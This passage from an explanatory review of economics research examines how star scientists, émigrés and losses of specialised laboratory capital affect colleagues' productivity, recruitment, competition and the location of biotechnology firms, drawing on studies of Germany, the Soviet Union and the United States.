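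The effect on the scientists' output depended heavily on what they had lost. Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler distinguish generic capital, which a laboratory can buy, from specialised capital, which scientists make for their own research. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that one scientist had spent 14 years developing. Losing specialised capital reduced scientists' output permanently, while those who lost only generic capital published less for two years at most.

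In their model, a scientist's output is

R = (1 − i)·A·K^β

where K is the stock of specialised capital, *i* is the share of her time that she spends building it, A is the productivity of her topic, and β measures how much specialised capital matters. If β is 0.5 and she has finished building (so *i* = 0), losing half of K costs her 29% of her output. She can go back to building, but that takes time away from producing papers, and by now her general equipment is older and less useful. She therefore never catches up with where she would have been, unless her old topic was nearly exhausted and the fire pushes her into a better one. Heads of older laboratories did tend to change topic and recover, though they may also have been more senior or had better access to money.

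Baruffaldi and Gaessler think their results are compatible with Waldinger's. A department can renovate its buildings and hire new people, but a scientist can't replace 14 years of work. If the instruments and samples of the scientists dismissed in Germany were of little use to anybody else, some of what Waldinger measured as the loss of people was the loss of things that only those people could use.

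### What happens when a star arrives

Agrawal and colleagues studied the opposite event. They followed 140 evolutionary biology departments in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008 and looked at what happened after each one hired its first star from 1985 onwards. In total, 106 departments did so. Their main equation was

E[Y_it] = exp(α·Star_i,t−1 + β·ln N_it + δ_t + μ_i)

Y is the outcome for department i in year t, and Star changes from 0 to 1 when the star arrives. The equation includes N, the number of scientists, when the outcome is the department's total output. δ_t and μ_i are year and department fixed effects.

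They also ran an event study, which replaces the single coefficient α with a separate one for each year from ten years before the star's arrival to eight years after it. The year just before the arrival is the baseline. If output had already been rising before the star came, the coefficients for those years would show it.

The table gives the percentage changes that the single coefficients imply, with 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors. The figures exclude papers that the star wrote without a coauthor from the department.

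| Outcome | Change after the star arrives | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Department's output, allowing for its size | +46% | +21% to +75% |
| Output per incumbent | −6% | −24% to +17% |
| Output of incumbents related to the star | +96% | +8% to +254% |
| Output of unrelated incumbents | −16% | −36% to +10% |
| Quality of new recruits | +64% | +16% to +131% |

Incumbents as a group showed no detectable gain. But the interval includes a gain of 17%, so they may still have gained something.

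The estimate for incumbents has another weakness. Departments that never hired a star have no arrival date to separate incumbents from later recruits, so Agrawal and colleagues had to leave them out. They could compare incumbents only with those in departments that hired stars in other years, which would make a gradual gain look too small.

Agrawal and colleagues count incumbents as related to the star if they had cited the star's work before the star arrived. Only 9% of incumbents had done so. Their output nearly doubled, but it had been only about 6% of all incumbents' output, so the gain is 0.12 citation-weighted publications a year when spread over all incumbents. The estimated fall among unrelated incumbents comes to about 0.30. This could be due to chance, but we might expect such a fall if departments moved money and vacancies towards the star's topic.

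Much of the gain for related incumbents seems to come from writing papers with the star. Each additional collaboration was associated with a 39% increase in their output, and controlling for collaborations reduced the estimated effect of the star's arrival from 96% to 31%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Agrawal and colleagues gave incumbents full credit for these joint papers, reasoning that they could have spent the time on other work. They report that dividing the credit among coauthors doesn't change their conclusions. However, incumbents choose whether to work with the star, and the most productive ones may be the most likely to do so.

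The clearest change was in recruitment. Agrawal and colleagues measured recruits' quality by the citation-weighted papers they had published before joining. Average quality rose in the year after the star's arrival, both for recruits who worked on the star's topics and for those who worked on other topics.

Better recruits could account for much of the 46% rise in the department's output. As a rough illustration, suppose a department has ten scientists who each produce 2 papers a year. If five leave and their successors are 64% more productive, average output rises from 2 papers to 2.64, or by 32%, even if the five who stayed produce no more than before.

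### Which departments benefited

Departments outside the top 25 gained the most. Their output rose by about 76% and the quality of their recruits more than tripled. In the top 25, total output hardly changed, recruits improved by about 55%, and incumbents' output fell by 46%. The star may not have caused all of that fall, because Agrawal and colleagues ranked departments by their output in the year before the star arrived. Some departments will have reached the top 25 through an unusually good year, and their output would have fallen anyway.

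*Why Stars Matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2014), an earlier version of the study, described the main beneficiaries as "mid-ranked institutions". The published version compares only the top 25 with all the others, so it can't show whether a department in the middle gains more than one near the bottom.

Weaker departments might gain more from a star because the star adds proportionally more to their existing knowledge. In the model that Agrawal and colleagues use, related colleagues' output rises by roughly *s* × φ, where *s* is the star's past work as a share of what the department already had on that topic, and φ is the percentage by which their output rises when local knowledge increases by 1%. If φ is 0.2, a star whose past work equals half of a small group's raises its members' output by 10%. In a large group, the same star's work might equal only a twentieth of the group's, for a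 gain of 1%. A strong department may also be able to attract good recruits without the star.

### Did the star cause the improvement?

Hiring a star, unlike the German dismissals, isn't a natural experiment. Stars can choose departments that are already improving, and a university that has just received a large donation may use it to hire a star and several other good scientists at once. Agrawal and colleagues tried to rule out both as explanations for a department's improvement after a star arrives.

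In the event study, departments' output and the quality of their recruits were roughly flat in the ten years before a star came. This makes it less likely that stars were joining departments that were already improving, but a donation that arrived shortly before the star might not show up in the earlier data.

They then looked at developmental biology at the same universities. It has a similar administrative structure to evolutionary biology, but its researchers work on different problems. If a university-wide windfall had paid for the star, developmental biologists should have benefited too. Their output didn't clearly change, while output in evolutionary biology rose by 40% relative to theirs. This is good evidence against a windfall for the whole university, but not against one for evolutionary biology alone.

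To test for that, Agrawal and colleagues controlled for grants from the division of the National Science Foundation that funds most research in evolutionary biology. The results barely changed. But the grant data wouldn't include private donations or money that the university promised the star.

Allowing each department to follow its own long-term trend shrank the estimated increase in output from 46% to 22%, but the improvement in recruits remained large. *Why Stars Matter* also used an instrumental variable: the number of stars at other universities who seemed likely to move to a particular university in a given year, judging by their career stage and past links with its region. The main results held, but the published article doesn't include this test.

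In the 2014 version, which used a sample of 255 departments, the gain for related incumbents was 49%, about half the later figure. The improvement in recruits was 68%, close to the 64% in the published article. The recruitment finding therefore seems less sensitive to the choice of departments.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that after a star left, the department's output fell by 17%, incumbents' output by 21% and the quality of recruits by 45%. The loss for incumbents conflicts with the German evidence, in which losing eminent colleagues had no detectable effect. One possible reason is that the American stars chose to leave, perhaps because they saw their departments getting worse.

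Even if the star caused the improvement in recruitment, the star may have done so by influencing appointments rather than by attracting good scientists. A star can demand, as a condition of accepting the job, that the department hire particular people. Departments took on only 2.8% more recruits in the three years after a star's arrival than in the three years before, so stars rarely seem to have brought large groups with them, but they could still have influenced who filled existing vacancies. If they did, a department that hires a star without giving the star any say over appointments might not see the same improvement.

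Agrawal and colleagues call their findings only "suggestive" of the size and nature of a star's effect. The exact percentages deserve little confidence, but the importance of recruitment is more believable because there is also evidence for it from the German dismissals, which had nothing to do with whether a department was improving.

### The émigré chemists in America

Some of the scientists whom Germany dismissed emigrated. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, studied how chemists who fled to the United States affected invention there. They compared research fields across the whole country, so their study concerns the effects of working on the same topic rather than at the same site.

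At German and Austrian universities, 93 of the 535 professors and lecturers in chemistry lost their posts, and 26 of them later worked in the United States. Moser and colleagues used patents because chemists patent a large share of their inventions. They identified 166 technology classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists had held American patents. Sixty of these classes included at least one patent by an émigré, and the other 106 served as the comparison group.

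| Patents by American inventors, per class and year | 1920–1932 | After the dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 |
| Other classes | 218.4 | 248.6 |

Excluding the émigrés' own patents, patenting rose by 138.0 a year in the émigrés' classes and by 30.2 in the others, a difference of 107.8. Allowing for foreign patents, the age of each technology and agreements between companies to share patents reduced the difference to 75.4, which is 31% of the average in the comparison classes.

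The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore used the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933 as an instrument, since those chemists are unlikely to have chosen their topics based on how fields would grow in America after 1933. This raised the estimated increase to 71%. They suggest the simpler estimate is too low because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company DuPont, for example, turned down the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

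The 71% figure may not be closer to the truth. It describes only the classes that émigrés entered because dismissed chemists had worked in them earlier. When Moser and colleagues allowed each class to follow its earlier trend, the estimates shrank, and they acknowledge the main results may be too high. The largest differences also appeared in the 1950s and early 1960s, when much else had changed in American chemistry.

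### Newcomers to chemistry

American inventors who had already been working in the émigrés' fields didn't drive the increase. Moser and colleagues followed 210,410 people who had patented in any of the 166 classes before 1933. For every additional 10% of an inventor's patents that fell in the émigrés' classes, the chance of patenting in a given year was 0.07 percentage points lower after the émigrés came. The estimate using the instrument is a fall of 0.22 points, or roughly 15% of the typical chance of about 1.4% a year. When they didn't adjust for career stage, the effect was slightly positive, so the safest conclusion is that established inventors didn't gain much.

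The increase came from people who were new to these fields. An additional 58.2 American inventors a year entered each of the émigrés' classes, equal to 35% of the average number entering a comparison class. Of these, 44.0 had no earlier patent in any of the 166 classes. Moser and colleagues conclude that the émigrés mainly attracted new people into chemical invention rather than drawing inventors from other branches of it.

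The raw numbers make this less certain. The number of first-time inventors entering the émigrés' classes rose from 92.0 to 112.1 per class per year, while the number entering the comparison classes fell from 143.8 to 109.0. That fall accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference between the two groups' changes. The Depression and the war may have reduced entry everywhere, in which case the émigrés prevented a similar fall in their own fields. But some young chemists may also have chosen an émigré's field over another branch of chemistry, which would have raised entry in one field by lowering it in the other.

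Moser and colleagues found that inventors switched between the two groups of classes in nearly equal numbers in each direction, both before and after 1933. This is evidence against a net shift among people who already had patents, but it doesn't show what first-time inventors would have done without the émigrés. Some of those first-time inventors may already have been working scientists who had never patented in these classes.

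Collaboration probably helped to bring newcomers into the émigrés' fields. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had 8 patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of them without an émigré co-inventor. Many may have been too young to patent before 1933, and émigrés presumably chose promising partners. Even so, 83% of the later patents were exclusively in the émigrés' fields, so these people's work there went beyond a single joint project.

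### New talent or another department's loss

The American biology departments, by contrast, mostly recruited established researchers. The median recruit had already been publishing at another university for 9.7 years, and three-quarters had done so for at least four. When a department with a star hired them, another university usually lost them. Agrawal and colleagues therefore think their results fit "splitting-the-pie" better than growing it, and they see no obvious case for a government to intervene in where stars work.

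When a department hires a scientist away from another university, its gain isn't necessarily a gain for science, even if that university replaces her. Suppose department A has a vacancy, and its star attracts a scientist from B who writes 5 papers a year. B replaces her with someone from C who writes 4, and C hires someone from industry who will write 3. A gains 5 papers a year, while B and C lose one each, so the total rises by 3. The total would also rise by 3 if A had no star and hired the person from industry itself, because the star in this example affects where people work but not how much they write.

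Several things could make the total larger. The scientist from B might write 6 papers at A because she now works with people on her own topic, which is plausible given the large gains among related incumbents. She might otherwise have left research. Or the star might persuade a good student to become a scientist instead of taking another job. Science would then gain everything the student produces, though the employer who would have hired the student would lose something.

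An economist can't tell these cases apart using only a department's own records. Agrawal and colleagues judged recruits by what they had published before they moved, so their measure of quality would rise just as much if nobody became more productive afterwards. An economist looking for a net gain would have to follow both the recruits and the departments they left, and find out what the people at the end of the chain of moves would otherwise have done.

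## Can stars and talented newcomers hold other researchers back?

Stars and talented newcomers can hold other researchers back, mainly by competing with people who work on the same problems. After eminent life scientists die, people who never worked with them publish more on their topics, and many of the extra papers are highly cited. When Soviet mathematicians came to the United States in the 1990s, Americans with similar specialties published less. It is much less clear that science as a whole lost anything in either case.

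### A star's field after the star's death

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) follows research fields instead of people to examine how a star's death affected rivals and strangers, whom studies of the star's coauthors leave out. The title alludes to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

They began with 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen by much the same criteria as in *Superstar Extinction*, and picked the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their average age at death was 61, and about half died after a long illness.

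The fields in this study are very small. The researchers started with every paper a star published as last author (the usual position for the head of a laboratory) in the five years before the star's death. They then found other papers on the same subject with PubMed's "related articles" function, which compares titles, abstracts and subject headings. The function ignores who wrote or cited a paper, so it doesn't favour the star's friends. Each of the star's papers, together with its related articles, forms one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, has 12 subfields, one of which consists of 72 articles related to his 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields between them.

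For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues found papers by living stars of similar age that were published in the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations. This gave them 31,142 more subfields, which had followed similar paths before the deaths. They left out the stars' own papers and divided the rest by whether any author had ever written with the star.

| Papers in the star's subfields | Change after the star's death | 95% interval |
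|---|---|---|
| With a former collaborator as author | −21% | −29% to −11% |
| All others | +9% | +3% to +15% |
| Total | +5% | −1% to +11% |

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, their output would fall from 11 to about 9, while non-collaborators' output would rise from 89 to about 97. Both changes grew over time. Non-collaborators also published more when the death was sudden, so stars arranging their succession can't explain the result.

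The researchers could identify only staff at American medical schools and people with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so a paper by a former coauthor in Japan would usually count as a non-collaborator's. Such coauthors probably also published less after the star's death, so the true increase among non-collaborators may be somewhat larger than 9%.

The extra papers were unusually influential. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1% for their year, and 26% more in the rest of the top 5%. The number of papers they published in the bottom 75% by citations hardly changed.

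Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. The newcomers took up the subfield's central questions but brought in ideas from elsewhere. Papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield increased by 14%, while those that did cite it didn't increase. Few of the new papers seem to have overturned the subfield's accepted views.

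### Blocked or discouraged?

A star can keep rivals out by rejecting their grant applications and manuscripts, but rivals may also stay away because they see no point in competing with somebody so far ahead. Azoulay and colleagues think discouragement is the better explanation, because only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before they died, and only three others had edited a journal. This is good evidence against formal control, but it doesn't rule out less visible kinds of blocking, since the data don't show whose manuscripts the stars had reviewed or whom they had recommended for jobs.

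The researchers also looked at which subfields attracted the most new work. The table shows the change in non-collaborators' papers after a star's death. The last four rows cover only the more-cited half of the stars.

| Characteristic | Subfields below the median | Subfields above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's grant funding | +1% | +18% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | +7% | +13% |
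| Similarity of the subfield's papers to the star's | +22% | +7% |
| How often coauthors' other coauthors also work together | +14% | +7% |
| Number of star's collaborators on grant panels | +14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's grants | +19% | +9% |

Non-collaborators mostly entered fields where the star had been especially eminent, as we would expect if eminence had put them off. They were less likely to enter where the field was close-knit or the star's collaborators controlled funding, so collaborators may be able to block newcomers even if the star didn't. However, the margins of error for the two groups overlap in every comparison, and Azoulay and colleagues present these results only as correlations.

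The row for grant funding also suggests a simpler explanation: a well-funded star's death can free up money for other researchers. The number of grants behind non-collaborators' papers rose by about 12% after a death. This fits the explanation, but the number would also have risen if outsiders had entered for other reasons and then needed grants.

A funder might stop a star from blocking rivals by changing the members of its grant panels more often, but that wouldn't help researchers who stay away because they expect to lose a fair competition.

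Science didn't clearly gain from the newcomers' work either. Their total output didn't rise, so their papers in the star's subfields replaced papers they would have written on other topics. The new papers were well cited, but they can't be compared with the ones they replaced, which were never written. In a working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", though they thought stars were unlikely to harm science overall. They also found that the newcomers were unusually likely to become stars themselves. In the published article, they declined to draw policy conclusions, partly because gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared methods.

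### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union brought Western mathematicians hundreds of new competitors at once. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West for decades. The authorities opened their letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. In 1936 a political campaign attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his main results for foreign journals, and Soviet mathematicians then published almost entirely at home.

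Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used this difference to compare Americans whose fields received many newcomers with those whose fields received few.

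George Borjas and Kirk Doran counted 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States, where 29,392 mathematicians were already active. Between 1992 and 2008 the average émigré published 27 papers, compared with 6.8 for the average American mathematician. Émigrés soon wrote about 12% of American papers in the ten fields where Soviet mathematicians had specialized most, but less than 4% in the ten where Americans had specialized most.

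The émigrés brought useful ideas. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked the Soviet visitor Nicolai Reshetikhin about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. The share of Americans' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. So if Americans in these fields published less, a lack of spillovers can't be the reason.

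Borjas and Doran measured each American's overlap with Soviet mathematics in three ways. Their index of similarity is

D = 1 − ½ Σ |a_j − s_j|

where a_j is the share of the American's papers in field j and s_j is the share of all Soviet papers in that field. Suppose there are three fields. An American publishes 50% of her papers in the first, 50% in the second and none in the third, and the Soviet shares are 40%, 10% and 50%. The differences are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so D = 1 − ½ × 1.0 = 0.5.

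The other measures are the correlation between the two sets of shares and an index of intensity, which is high when an American works in the fields where Soviet mathematicians published most. The researchers then estimated

y_it = α_i + δ_t + f(experience_it) + θ·(T_t × Overlap_i) + e_it

Here y_it is the output of mathematician i in year t, α_i and δ_t are individual and year fixed effects, and T_t is 1 from 1992 onwards. The coefficient θ is the extra change in yearly output for a mathematician with an overlap of 1 rather than 0. Standard errors are in brackets.

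| Measure of overlap | Papers a year | Citations to a year's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −0.133 (0.036) | −19.6 (1.6) |
| Intensity | −0.047 (0.028) | −14.8 (1.3) |
| Similarity | −1.523 (0.113) | −69.2 (4.6) |

Borjas and Doran calculate from the first row that, because of the influx, a mathematician whose work was perfectly correlated with Soviet mathematics published about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than one whose work was uncorrelated with it. That is a third of the average American's output. But the highest correlation among the ten Americans who had published most was 0.63. For the average American supervisor of doctoral students, the correlation was 0.09, which implies a loss of only 0.2 papers over the 17 years.

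The size of the effect also depends heavily on the measure. With the index of intensity, the fall in papers is not clearly distinguishable from zero. With the index of similarity, a mathematician who scores 0.4 loses nearly half a paper a year compared with one who scores 0.1. People who publish in many fields tend to score higher on that index, and they are usually prolific. Some of them would probably have slowed down anyway, so the last row may exaggerate the effect. The fall in citations is more convincing because it is clear in all three rows.

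### Who lost most

The influx also reduced the number of outstanding papers by Americans in the most affected fields. Americans in the top quarter for correlation published about 18% fewer papers that ranked among the most-cited 10% for their year, while those in the bottom quarter showed no clear change.

Writing with an émigré seems to have protected highly exposed Americans, since those who did so published about as many top papers as before. But these Americans may have been unusually good to begin with. Only 2.8% of all the Americans, and 5.7% of those whose fields overlapped most with Soviet mathematics, ever wrote with an émigré.

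Young mathematicians suffered most. Among mathematicians with less than ten years' experience, those whose work was perfectly correlated with Soviet mathematics became about three times as likely to stop publishing in a given year as those whose work was uncorrelated with it. There was no clear effect on more experienced mathematicians by this measure. Young mathematicians whose university hired an émigré were also about 10 percentage points more likely to move to another institution, while their older colleagues were no more likely to move.

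Borjas and Doran report that mathematicians who left a university that had hired an émigré went to places that published 91% fewer papers. This figure is hard to interpret because the émigrés often went to elite universities, and almost anyone who leaves one moves down. Borjas and Doran adjusted for each mathematician's own record but not for the size or rank of the university they left. Among mathematicians who moved, those whose work overlapped more with Soviet mathematics didn't clearly end up at lower-ranked institutions.

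The effects on students differed by supervisor. Doctoral students with an émigré supervisor went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, though the best students may have sought out the émigrés. Students whose American supervisors had Soviet-style specialties published less than before. Only about 3% of students had an émigré supervisor, so Borjas and Doran estimate a small average loss for students as a whole.

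### Did American mathematics grow?

Total output could still have risen if the émigrés published more than the Americans lost. Borjas and Doran used output before 1992 to predict what the Americans would have published without the influx. They predicted 9,482 papers a year for 1992 to 1999. The Americans published 8,875 a year and the émigrés 371, for a total of 9,245. The shortfall of about 236 papers a year is small enough to be due to chance.

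A different method, covering the years up to 2008, puts the total 284 papers a year higher than it would have been without the influx. That difference is again not distinguishable from no change, and by this method even the loss among the Americans could be due to chance.

The predictions are also rough. The Americans whose work overlapped least with Soviet mathematics published 39% more than the first method predicted, even though few émigrés worked in their fields. An error that large makes it hard to judge how much of the shortfall in other fields was due to the émigrés.

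The number of papers is a poor measure of knowledge when space in journals is limited. If journals print the same number of papers as before, better mathematicians can only replace worse ones, so the count stays the same even if the theorems improve. The quality of the papers is then a better measure. Total citations were slightly higher than predicted, but the margin of error was much larger than the gain. Borjas and Doran see a "plausible (though weak)" case that slightly more interesting theorems replaced less interesting ones, but they add that a dull proof may later turn out to be the foundation of an important one.

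All these totals are for the United States, and they leave out whatever mathematics the émigrés would have done at home.

### The mathematicians who stayed in the Soviet Union

If newcomers harm people who work on the same topics, researchers in the country the newcomers left should benefit. In *Which Peers Matter*, Borjas and Doran tested this with the 11,173 Soviet mathematicians who didn't emigrate. They separated the effects of losing competitors in the same fields, colleagues at the same institution, and collaborators.

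Mathematicians who lost many peers may have differed in other ways from those who lost few. Borjas and Doran therefore used the share of each person's peers who had Jewish surnames as an instrument, with separate shares for competitors, colleagues and collaborators. Mathematicians with such names were more likely to emigrate (17.4%, compared with 7.8% of the others) because of antisemitism and Israel's offer of citizenship. Hardly anyone had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so people can't have chosen their fields or coauthors with its collapse in mind.

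Each coefficient is the change in a mathematician's papers per year if all of their peers of that kind had emigrated. The last column gives the effect of losing 10% of those peers, as a share of the average output of 0.8 papers a year.

| Peers who emigrated | Coefficient | Standard error | Effect of losing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | +0.529 | 0.295 | +7% |
| Colleagues | +0.448 | 0.365 | +6% |
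| Collaborators, in most cases | −0.007 | 0.184 | 0% |
| Collaborators, for the 5% of mathematicians with the best coauthors | −0.638 | 0.190 | −8% |

Output fell most among mathematicians who lost excellent coauthors, in line with the evidence from star deaths. They published less even when Borjas and Doran excluded papers written with émigrés. Losing ordinary coauthors made no difference on average, perhaps because the harm from losing their ideas offset the benefit of no longer competing with them.

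The gain from losing competitors falls just short of statistical significance in this table, but it is clear when coauthors share the credit for a paper, and also when the count includes only leading journals. Émigrés largely stopped publishing in Russian journals, which left more space there for those who stayed. But the stayers also did better in leading international journals, so they probably gained something besides space. Soviet scientists often waited years for somebody in a research post to retire, and emigration suddenly opened many of these posts.

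The estimate for colleagues is too imprecise to tell us much. It is consistent with losing a tenth of one's colleagues causing either a gain of 14% or a loss of about 4%. Borjas and Doran describe this as no consistent effect, which agrees with Waldinger's results for Germany but adds little to them.

These results seem to conflict with the study of star deaths, where the gains went to outsiders rather than to the star's established competitors. Much of the conflict may come from different definitions of a field. Borjas and Doran divide all of mathematics into 63 fields, while a typical subfield in the life science study contained fewer than 100 papers by the time the star died. A researcher who moved from one small subfield to the next would count as an outsider in the life science study, but might have counted as an existing competitor in the mathematics study.

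### When posts and funding grow

The American results come from a period when the job market was unusually bad. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates at PhD-granting mathematics departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell at the 82 leading departments. In 1991, 12% of new mathematics PhDs were unemployed. When Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, all refused.

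The losses probably came from competition for journal space as well as jobs, because mathematicians compete for that space across borders. Borjas and Doran found that among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, the losses were larger where more émigrés arrived, and also where mathematicians published mainly in internationally shared journals. Ten countries are too few to show how much each kind of competition mattered.

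A field with growing resources should fare better. In the model from *Which Peers Matter*, when the number of researchers grows by a proportion *m* and resources grow by *k*, the extra output that one more researcher brings changes by

(φ − *s*) × *m* + *s* × *k*

where φ again measures the strength of spillovers and *s* the share of output that depends on resources. The change is zero when *k* = (1 − φ/*s*) × *m*. With the earlier invented values of 0.2 for φ and 0.3 for *s*, a 10% influx does no harm if resources grow by at least 3.3%. Resources therefore don't have to keep pace with the newcomers, provided that spillovers are reasonably strong. If there are no spillovers, they do.

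The American evidence doesn't test this prediction, because federal funding for university research in mathematics fell slightly in real terms during the 1990s. That fall may explain why the losses were at least as large after 2000 as in the 1990s. The timing of any growth also matters, because a young mathematician who has left for Wall Street is unlikely to come back when new posts appear five years later.

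Borjas and Doran point out that a talented newcomer may also attract money that others can use, which would make *k* rise along with *m*. But when they extend the model to several fields, people in the field that receives the most newcomers can still lose after resources have caught up, because results on the same topic partly replace one another. Some resources are also hard to expand. A funder can pay for more posts within a year, but leading researchers still have limited time to read new work and decide what deserves attention.

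## Did star scientists determine where biotechnology firms grew?

American biotechnology firms tended to start in regions where star scientists were already working, at least until the mid-1980s. But stars founded or worked with some of these firms, so the pattern is only weak evidence that a star's neighbours benefit. The evidence also comes from regressions rather than a natural experiment. Because no outside event determined where the stars worked, other explanations are harder to rule out than they were for the German dismissals or the sudden deaths.

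### A technique learned at the bench

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, reported a way to take a gene from one organism and insert it into another. Bacteria could then make proteins useful as drugs, such as insulin. According to *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*, Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976, and a similar partnership founded Biogen two years later. By 1990 the United States had about 700 biotechnology firms.

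At first, few people could use the new technique, because they had to learn it in a laboratory that already did. Zucker, Darby and Brewer (1994), in *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, contrast this with high-temperature superconductors, a discovery that any competent chemist could repeat after reading about it. Genetic engineering spread mostly from person to person. Zucker, Darby and Armstrong (2001), in *Commercializing Knowledge*, report that 81% of new authors in GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences, first published there with a coauthor who already had.

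Lynne Zucker and her coauthors call this "natural excludability". People who hold such knowledge can keep others from using it without a patent, by keeping them out of the laboratory. They can therefore sell it, usually for shares in a company, and some scientists made hundreds of millions of dollars this way. The advantage is temporary. By the end of the 1980s, graduate schools taught the technique routinely, and discovering a gene sequence was no longer enough to earn a doctorate at a major university.

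### Counting stars and firms

If only a few scientists could do the work, firms that needed it should have started near them. Zucker, Darby and Brewer tested this in a study published in the *American Economic Review* in 1998. In *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology*, Zucker and Darby (1998) define a star as anyone who by 1990 had reported more than 40 genetic sequences or written at least 20 articles reporting them. Worldwide, 327 people met this threshold. According to Ohio State University, they published almost 22 times as many articles as the average scientist in the field.

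The figures below come from the 1994 draft, which counted 337 stars, so the published estimates may differ somewhat. Zucker and colleagues divided the United States into 183 economic areas and located each star by the address on their articles. They counted a star as active in a given year if he or she had published at least three sequence articles in the three years ending with that one. They found 751 biotechnology enterprises, of which 511 were new firms and 150 were new units of existing firms. The rest were joint ventures or hard to classify.

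They used a Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events such as the founding of a firm. In simplified form, it is

log λ_i = a + b·Stars_i + c·Collaborators_i + d·Universities_i + f·VentureCapital_i

where λ_i is the expected number of firms in area i. Because the left side is a logarithm, one more star multiplies the expected number by exp(b). If b is 0.411, an area that would otherwise have 4 firms should have about 6.

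To reduce the risk that their results reflected firms attracting stars, Zucker and colleagues used conditions around 1980 to predict how many firms founded between 1981 and 1989 existed in each area at the start of 1990. The percentages in this table are calculated from their coefficients. Each row includes the controls from the rows above it.

| Control added | One more active star | One more top university | One more venture capital firm |
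|---|---|---|---|
| Stars' active collaborators | +92% | | |
| Universities and federal grants | +31% | +93% | |
| Venture capital firms | +72% | +183% | −4% |
| Employment and earnings | +51% | +247% | −4% |
| Biotechnology firms founded in 1976–80 | +40% | −8% (not distinguishable from zero) | −1% (not distinguishable from zero) |

Stars predicted later firms in every version of the regression, even when Zucker and colleagues compared areas with the same number of early firms. The size of the effect is much less certain, because it falls from 92% to 31% when the regression includes universities, then rises to 72% when venture capital is added. Estimates often change this much when the explanations are correlated, and only 18 universities counted as having a top department. Areas such as Boston and San Francisco had top universities, stars and investors, so a regression can't easily separate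 their effects.

The result for collaborators, who had written with a star but weren't stars themselves, is another reason for caution. In the fourth row's regression, each active collaborator was associated with 16% fewer firms. The regression would therefore predict about 10% fewer firms in an area with one star and three active collaborators than in an otherwise similar area with neither. Zucker and colleagues suggest that training collaborators takes up energy that stars could have put into founding firms, but they acknowledge that the estimate for collaborators was unstable.

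### Venture capital and the year 1985

Zucker and colleagues were surprised to find a negative coefficient on venture capital, since many people credited investors with creating the industry. Each venture capital firm was associated with about 1.5% more biotechnology firms when they left out stars and universities, but the association became negative when they included them.

Investors probably didn't prevent firms from starting. Zucker and colleagues suggest that areas rich in venture capital may have had fewer but larger firms, each employing several stars. They concede that this explanation is doubtful, because they found the same negative effect on new units of existing companies, which venture capitalists don't usually finance. The overlap between investors and top universities may have distorted the estimate instead. *Commercializing Knowledge*, which measured firms' success rather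 than where they started, found that venture capital usually helped.

A second regression used yearly data on all 183 areas from 1976 to 1989. It allowed the effect of stars to shrink as their number grew, and to change after 1985. Up to 1985, an area's first active star was associated with 46% more new firms a year. From 1986, the figure was about 3%.

This decline is perhaps the best evidence for natural excludability. If firms had settled near stars only because stars live in pleasant cities with good universities, the advantage should have lasted. Instead, it disappeared at about the time firms could hire ordinary graduates who knew the technique. But the industry was also maturing by then, and later firms may have located near earlier ones for other reasons.

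### Selling knowledge to the firm next door

Firms near stars could have benefited from knowledge spillovers, for example if their employees attended seminars or heard about a discovery in a bar. Or they might have paid for the knowledge by hiring the star, giving the star shares or agreeing to do research together.

Zucker and Darby summarise a study they did with Armstrong, which tried to tell whether Californian firms benefited from university stars through casual contact or through collaboration. Firms near productive stars had more products in development, but this advantage came entirely from firms whose scientists had written articles with the stars. If ideas had spread through casual contact, nearby firms without joint articles should have done better too.

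A joint article generally means that people worked together in the laboratory, so it is a reasonable sign of a deal between a star and a firm. It doesn't show that the star made the firm successful, because stars could choose whom to work with and presumably preferred firms with money and good scientists. By 1985, nine of the ten American biotechnology firms that later had the highest market values had published with stars. Because these ten were chosen for their later success, the count leaves out any firms that worked with stars and failed, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

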